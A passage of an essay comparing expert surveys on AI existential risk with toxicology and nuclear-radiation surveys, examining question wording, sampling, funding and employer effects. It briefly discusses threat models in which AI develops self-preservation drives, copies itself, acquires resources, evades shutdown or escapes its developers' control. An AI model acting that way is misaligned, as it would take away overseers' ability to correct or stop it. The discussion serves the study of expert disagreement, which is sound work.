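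Some people did leave because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read them and declined to take part. 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 38% to about 32%. The larger uncertainty is about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened it, because nobody has direct evidence of their opinions.

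The UCL team, which offered no payment, also expects some self-selection among its participants. AI Impacts criticizes it for not reporting any attempt to measure the bias. The two teams drew on different populations. UCL's list came from an online archive of papers and included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. AI Impacts contacted only authors from its six conferences and journals. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that these left out the main AI ethics conferences.

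The result depends partly on which researchers were surveyed. About half of UCL's participants agreed that AGI is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A sample with more people who thought AGI inevitable would have produced a higher overall percentage.

### Funding and framing

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey by AI Impacts, which has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. All three funders have ties to the movement that made extinction from AI a priority, and critics suspect that their interests shaped the questions. Dietterich said that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction, and he objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a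 machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to participants, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias to please people who wanted bias. Grace also told Scientific American that someone should run at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously.

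That answers the charge of rigging well, but it is a weaker answer to the milder charge that funders influence which questions researchers ask, though this is true of most research. Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to the 38% figure. The three direct questions left out the assumption and got higher shares, from 41% to 51%, so the assumption alone can't explain the result. It may still have had some influence on those answers, since participants had already answered the question that contained it.

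An open question can be slanted too. Asking for "one thing" leaves out any worry that a respondent ranks below the first. The UCL team also had its own view, and presents its 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term risks. Neither figure measures how dangerous AI researchers think AI is overall. The difference in questions is probably the main cause of the gap between 3.4% and 38%, since it can produce the whole gap even if both samples are perfect.

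### Dates and definitions

The AI Impacts figures are also three years old. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results had not been published when the FAQ appeared. Opinion can move quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though the expected arrival of machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

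*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts participants preferred slower progress. This may be a large shift in opinion, but the 2023 question asked which pace would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, and its slowest option was "much slower", with no option to stop.

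Definitions of disaster differ even more. In LEAP's ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. A single airliner crash caused by AI could meet that standard. The Delphi study counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, and an earlier forecasting tournament used a threshold of about 800 million. An economist who gives 62% on the first definition and a safety researcher who gives 10% on the last may therefore hold the same view of the risk.

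### The LEAP question that changed meaning

Answers to a well-designed question can still be misreported. LEAP had panelists predict the panel's own vote because no official statistic will record whether AI progress was "rapid" by 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the vote would go to the rapid scenario, 28% to the slow one and 49% to the moderate one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to reading these predicted vote shares as probabilities, and the institute then corrected its report.

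A scenario's expected share of the vote can be very different from its probability of winning. A panelist who was certain of a 23–49–28 split would expect the rapid scenario to get 23% of the vote but give it no chance of winning. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone would pick "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would, which gives the same expected share but a 23% chance of winning. The institute also corrected a smaller fault in the original report, which left out that panelists would choose the scenario closest to reality, even if some details didn't match.

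The mistake matters for comparing professions because economists in the institute's other survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance. That figure and LEAP's 23% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI experts think rapid progress is more likely than economists do.

### What a sound comparison would need

A fair test would put the same questions, in the same order and the same month, to random samples from a known list of each profession's members. It would ask for both a probability and a main worry, state how many deaths count as a catastrophe and by when, and look up some of the people who didn't reply. LEAP already gives its groups the same questions at the same time, but its groups of 68 to 119 people are too small to reveal modest differences. Reliably detecting a gap between 38% and 48% would take about 380 answers from each profession. At AI Impacts' response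 rate, that means writing to about 2,500 people in each.

Doctors and lawyers would be the easiest to sample because licensing bodies keep registers of them. The survey team could find machine-learning researchers through the author names on conference papers. AI safety researchers have no register, and many would also appear on the machine-learning list, so the team would have to decide which group they belong to before seeing their answers.

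## Do training and argument explain the gap?

Wording and sampling can't explain the whole gap, because people who answer identical questions in the same survey still disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) On the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field suspects that many of the unconcerned experts have never encountered the arguments for concern. If so, reading or a long conversation should narrow the gap, and researchers have tried both.

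### Tools or agents

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought the risks overstated tended to hold what Field calls the "controllable tool" view, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. People with this view also wanted AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

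| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

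The professions differ little on self-preservation. They differ much more on whether an off switch would always work and whether today's methods lead to AGI, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

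### Does ignorance cause unconcern?

Field asked how well people knew terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" it, but the true share was higher.) Another 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways to keep checking AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

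These differences sound large, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about it. Nor does the correlation show that the worry is justified. People who can explain how homeopaths dilute their remedies are probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, but that isn't a reason for others to believe in it.

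The sample makes the problem worse. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. They made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people, but probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). Seven people are enough to establish a gap this wide between them and the others, but they can't represent safety researchers everywhere. Their ratings of the off-switch statement add up to nine, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise agreement among respondents who knew it from 15% to a little over 20%. Some of the apparent effect of knowledge is therefore an effect of profession.

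An experiment in the middle of the survey tested the idea more directly. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected to arguments that extend a trend line into the future.

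Field takes the small changes as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments. This is hard to reconcile with the other conclusion, that unfamiliarity causes much of the skepticism, because reading unfamiliar arguments should then have some effect. But five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and about 22 of the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey read each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

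People who are unconcerned about AI risk have also accused concerned people of ignorance. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reported that most of the 118 machine-learning researchers who answered thought that worries about future AI rested largely on misunderstandings of the field. They mainly complained that outsiders saw a few impressive examples and didn't realize how narrow the systems were. That was a reasonable correction in 2017, but much of it is now out of date.

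### Eight weeks of argument

A far stronger treatment than Field's followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology forecast threats to humanity, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that some discussion while they worked through a long list of other questions couldn't make up for that.

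So the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

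Everyone made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's positions. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

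The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population under one million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

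### Four explanations for the stalemate

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other. At the end of the study, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the groups' lists matched fairly well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. This matters because the skeptics could repeat most of the concerned group's points while missing the assumption those points depended on.

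Perhaps the groups expected different things to happen soon. To test this, the team collected about 250 possible cruxes from the participants and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table shows the median answers for five of the questions. Without assuming any of these events, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 25% and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

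| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
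| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The question about METR's verdict was the best one for bringing the groups together, but knowing the answer would narrow the typical pair of opponents' 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no", because the concerned would become a little less worried if years passed without such a finding. A "yes" would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten, to 1%, and leave the groups about as far apart as before.

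Skeptics with consistent beliefs can't expect any near-term event to change their estimates much. Their estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Skeptics could still change their minds dramatically, but they would have to consider that unlikely beforehand.

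The participants' forecasts of their own reactions were also unreliable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about AIs killing people in two events, they said such events would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, they said 17%, which was below their starting estimate, though one of them said 90% and another 6%. Most concerned participants also said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several later lowered them because of new attention to AI policy.

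The disagreement shrinks a lot over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that the next thousand years would bring one of a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives. But the concerned placed most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

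The skeptics explained the 405 years in several ways. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and firms take a long time to adopt new technology. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance to powerful AI being built by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned. They still took AI risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies.

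Timing matters a great deal for what a government should do this decade, but it doesn't explain why the groups expected such different speeds. Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed about what counts as evidence.

### Long arguments against track records

The skeptics reasoned that extinction would require someone to build a superintelligent AI, the AI to acquire a dangerous goal, people to fail to notice or stop it, and the AI to then kill everyone, including people in remote places. The concerned participants focused on what survival would require, which was that people solve alignment, governments cooperate, and companies be careful while they compete. One concerned participant called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

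The choice of which outcome needs a special explanation can greatly change the estimated risk. If extinction needs five independent things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival needs five independent things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 77% and the risk is 23%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Neither set of probabilities looks extreme, and most of the difference comes from that choice. The steps aren't really independent, though. A world that handles alignment badly will probably handle cooperation badly too, so five successes in a row and five failures in a row are both more likely than the multiplication suggests.

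The skeptics used track records to decide which outcome was normal. They noted that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, that new technologies usually spread slowly, and that most predictions of technological doom, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, have failed. They thought a theory of what AI might do could be interesting, but they wanted to see AI actually seek power before relying on the theory.

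The concerned answered that track records are only useful if you know which record applies, and that nobody has ever shared a planet with something much smarter than people. They also cited a track record of their own, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter.

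One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned use long theoretical arguments because they have to explain why the future will break with the past, whereas skeptics can simply say that this has never happened. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for good judgment is probably weaker than its supporters think. The same reader noted that safety researchers have something to gain from believing the arguments, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history.

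I find the reply about reliability persuasive as a reason to distrust 25%, but it does less to support 0.1%.

A long argument that is probably wrong can still have a 2% chance of being right, which is twenty times the skeptics' median. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one six-year forecasting project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and over that period it is usually a good guess that little will change. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting events decades away.

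Professions differ in which kind of evidence they trust. Field uses machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems visible in current systems, and a philosophical approach, which considers very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments. Most academics and engineers in Field's survey probably learned the engineering approach at work. The economists who cited the slow payoff from electricity and computers reason from track records, much as superforecasters do.

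It is much less clear whether training creates these habits. People may choose an occupation that suits the way they already think, and superforecasters earn the title by scoring well rather than by completing a course. Rosenberg and colleagues list training, personality and social incentives as possible causes without choosing between them. The institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so the groups may have differed in temperament before they discussed AI.

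### Whose forecasts have held up?

The 2022 tournament partly tests the two standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

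The experts did better on AI. The institute looked at the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of progress.

| Measure of AI progress | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
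| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by much more. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, but there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected technology in general to move fast.

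The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about existential risk, and found essentially no correlation. Short-term scores therefore don't show whom to trust about 2100. The four AI measures are also closely related, so they are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be.

A later comparison points the same way on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI researchers had come closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but also reported that those forecasts had been too slow.

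### Have demonstrations moved the skeptics?

In 2023 the skeptics said that demonstrations of AI's abilities would influence their views, and AI has since demonstrated many. On the collaboration's question about AI's forecasting skill, the median skeptic gave a 19% chance of a "yes" by 2030 and said that a "yes" would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on standard questions by November 2026. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, meaning questions about what would follow if some event happened. The collaboration relied on conditional questions, and there is little evidence that humans answer them well either.

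However, the skeptics said they would be most worried by evidence of AI seeking power or escaping control, rather than by skill at mathematics or forecasting, and the METR question doesn't close until the end of 2030.

The available forecasts don't show a surge of alarm. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01% and 0.73%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that when LEAP asked experts in 2026 how likely AI was to directly kill more than a tenth of the world's population, they answered 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

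The two groups of experts were different people, and the tournament's group included specialists in existential risk, so the fall from 5% to 2% may only reflect who was asked. The similar 2030 figures imply a higher risk per year in the 2026 forecast, which covered fewer than five years, than in the 2022 forecast, which covered about eight. LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, as described earlier, but a bigger impact doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely. The only fair test of the skeptics' promise would be to ask the same 11 people the same question again.

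### Fast AI and slow institutions

Some researchers accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that its capabilities will decide what happens to society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They argue that many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously and ignore the bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to protect people. Others recognize the bottlenecks but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

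They use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, and a cleverer model doesn't by itself make patients respond sooner. The discussion usually stops there, but they also want to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. If AI's effects depend on thousands of such slow steps, society has some time to notice problems and fix them. And if capable models will be widely available, aligning each one can't be the only defense, so hospitals, banks and governments also need to be able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

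The position is strong because it doesn't need AI progress to stall, so a new benchmark record doesn't weaken it as it would weaken a prediction of slow progress. It also gives the collaboration's skeptics a better reason for their late dates than a general feeling that the world changes slowly, because researchers can measure how long a trial, a law or a reorganization takes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. This view is close to Field's tool view, but its supporters know the safety literature well, so they don't hold it out of ignorance.

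Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks whose results a computer can check and how it performs on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and the result could change their minds about how soon AI might automate AI research.

The main objection is that bottlenecks mostly slow down people who follow rules. A drug company has to wait for a clinical trial, but a criminal can launch a new cyberattack without waiting for approval, and so could an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones also needs few outside permissions. Kapoor and colleagues propose investing in resilience, which helps against an attack whether a person or a machine launched it. That works if defenses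 can improve as fast as attacks do, but we can't tell in advance whether they can, either from a long argument or from the track record of slower technologies.

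## Do employers and incentives shape what experts see?

People's standards of evidence may depend partly on who pays them. Researchers have measured this best among toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things. Toxicologists can seldom test a suspect chemical on people, so their work depends largely on how far they trust tests on rats and mice.

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and found that those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government. They called this difference affiliation bias. The industry toxicologists were generally somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on people. But when a test had found that a chemical caused cancer, they were less confident that the result applied to humans.

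The same group repeated the survey abroad. In 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society and received 150 answers (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*). A year later they received 312 answers from the 857 members of the British society (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*). The table gives the share who agreed with two statements. The "general" statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The "cancer" statement was that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

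| Employer | US, cancer | Canada, general | Canada, cancer | Britain, general | Britain, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 68.2% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Universities | 48.9% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Government | 52.7% | 68.4% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 35.2% |

On the cancer statement, the gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. By a rough calculation, chance could have produced either of the two smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain why the gap runs in the same direction in all three surveys.

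Industry toxicologists trust animal tests less when the results point to cancer. This looks self-interested, but there is also a respectable scientific reason for it. Experimenters give animals very large doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some cancers appear only at high doses. Someone can therefore believe that animal tests predict poisoning well but are less reliable for cancer. Government toxicologists in Britain also became more doubtful when the statement was about cancer, by 15 points compared with 22 in industry. Working in industry seems to have added to a doubt that was already common in the profession.

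### Influence, selection and composition

Experts at different employers could judge risk differently for several reasons. Pay, career prospects and daily experience at a company may change what people believe (influence). People who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company (selection). Or companies may employ more men, conservatives or chemists, who may see less risk wherever they work (composition). Composition would produce a gap even if nobody had chosen an employer because of their views on risk.

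The British survey suggests that employer influence isn't the whole explanation. Academics were more likely than industry staff, by more than 15 percentage points, to rate chemical pollution at work and prescription drugs as moderate or high risks, but the gap was also that large for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors. A chemical company has little to gain from its staff being unconcerned about suntanning. Perhaps industry toxicologists score most hazards low, much as Sjöberg's churchgoers tended to score everything high or low.

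Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards in the British survey higher than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry staff. Work experience also differed in Canada, where industry toxicologists had done more product testing and worked more with human subjects, while academics had done more research and less risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded that affiliation had a real effect, but that they couldn't separate its causes with 37 to 60 people in each category.

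Toxicologists' gender and general outlook were even associated with how they read a table of results. The Canadian participants looked at a two-year experiment in which male and female rats and mice had received an unnamed chemical, and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each of the four groups of animals. Only eight agreed with the official expert panel on all four. Women and people who rated nuclear power plants as a high risk tended to see stronger evidence. Those two characteristics and two others accounted for 16% of the variance in the readings. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* claims more generally that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

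### Fields and employers on nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste, and its data can be used to compare the effects of training and employment. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They were also more opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented, and wanted stricter environmental rules.

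Employers mattered independently of field. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations, private research laboratories or as business consultants. The toxicology surveys put all government scientists in one category, but here federal scientists differed from state and local ones. The federal government ran the nuclear weapons complex and had to dispose of its waste, while states and towns would have to live near it, so the scientists' views match their employers' interests. The same pattern would appear if people who distrusted nuclear technology avoided federal laboratories. With a thousand participants, a fairly small difference can be statistically significant, so these results are better evidence that field and employer both have effects than that either effect is large.

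Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, later surveyed biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. Men saw substantially less risk from nuclear technologies than women did, and differences in scientific training or in attitudes to nature and technology didn't explain the gap. The effects of gender and field added together, so a profession of mostly male physicists would look less worried than one with many female biologists, even if no one's job had influenced their views.

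Professions may also differ in their members' politics. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that for certain elite groups, growing concern about new technologies partly stood in for a broader criticism of American society. The next study tested political and social values directly, on a question whose answer could change a government's costs by hundreds of billions of dollars.

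### Radiation limits and the cleanup bill

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, but the effect of very small doses is hard to measure. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes ten extra cancers in a population. Under the "linear no-threshold" model, risk is proportional to dose, so one unit would cause 0.1 extra cancers on average. Under a threshold model, one unit might cause none. Under a "supralinear" model, small doses do more harm per unit than large ones, so one unit would cause more than 0.1.

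The choice between these models determines how much a safety limit is worth. If a regulator cuts the permitted dose from 100 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) a year to 10, the linear model implies that people exposed up to the limit would suffer 90% fewer radiation-caused cancers. If there is a threshold at 200 millirem, the same cut would prevent none. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) cites a government estimate that the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would cost $35 billion with a limit of 100 millirem, but over $1 trillion with a limit below 10. The cost of cleaning up old weapons plants contaminated with plutonium also depends on which model is chosen.

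Barke and colleagues surveyed two groups they expected to disagree. One was 872 scientists and engineers at four federal laboratories, two of which do nuclear weapons work. The other was 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has criticized nuclear programs since its founding in 1969. All had at least a master's degree. Sandia, one of the four laboratories, paid for the data collection. The researchers asked which model was most likely to be correct and, separately, which model safety standards should assume.

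| Model | Laboratories: likely correct | Union members: likely correct | Laboratories: use for standards | Union members: use for standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

Many scientists in both groups wanted standards to assume a more dangerous curve than the one they believed in. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the Union members chose a more dangerous curve for standards, and under 1% of either group chose a less dangerous one. Scientists at the weapons laboratories and their critics in the Union were about equally willing to err on the side of safety, but they started from different beliefs about the facts.

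Barke and colleagues found that, among scientists who thought the threshold model was correct, those with more egalitarian views were more likely to shift all the way to the supralinear model for standards. The study measured egalitarianism by how strongly scientists agreed with statements such as that society needs a "fairness revolution". Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of this shift by 1.35. The average Union member scored about 1.5 points higher than the average laboratory scientist, which implies odds roughly 55% higher. Scientists were less likely to make the shift if they accepted imposing small risks on people for society's benefit, wanted experts rather than the public to decide, or gave more weight to jobs than to the environment.

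People who thought that scientific knowledge changes through revolutions were also more likely to choose the supralinear model, perhaps because they expected today's best guess to be overturned. Life scientists had nearly double the odds of choosing it compared with otherwise similar scientists in other fields. Liberal or conservative ideology made no detectable difference, though it probably overlaps too much with egalitarianism for the analysis to separate their effects cleanly.

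Once the analysis included these values, belonging to a laboratory or to the Union had no detectable effect on the shift. This is limited evidence against employer influence, because the two groups had shifted at nearly the same rate to begin with. They differed mostly over which curve was correct, which the analysis didn't address. Controlling for values could also hide an employer's influence. If twenty years at a weapons laboratory made scientists less egalitarian, and that made them less cautious, the laboratory would have caused the change, but it would appear in the analysis as an effect of their values.

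The Union is also a membership organization that people join because they share its concerns, so the comparison is only partly between employers. Together, all the beliefs and characteristics in the analysis accounted for about 17% of the variation in who made the shift.

In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that accumulated evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, which neither group had preferred. Only 12% of the laboratory scientists and 21% of the Union members had thought it most likely.

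### Company staff and academics on AI

AI experts show a similar gap between universities and companies. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported the views of 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. The experts answered between August and October 2024, and about 12% of the people on the researchers' list took part. Two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 21% at private companies.

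| View | Universities | Companies | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | – | – |
| Little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | – | – |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% | 36% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 30% | 53% |

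Company staff were only a little more optimistic than academics about AI's effect on the country, but they trusted companies much more. As with the toxicologists, the gap was widest on questions that reflected on the employer. Self-interest could explain this, but so could knowledge, since people inside a company can see how carefully it works and most academics can't.

On the question about AI's long-term effect, the gap between men and women was 27 points, about three times the eight-point gap between AI companies and universities. If the share of women were 15 points lower in AI companies than in universities, as it was among British toxicologists, that alone would produce about four of the eight points.

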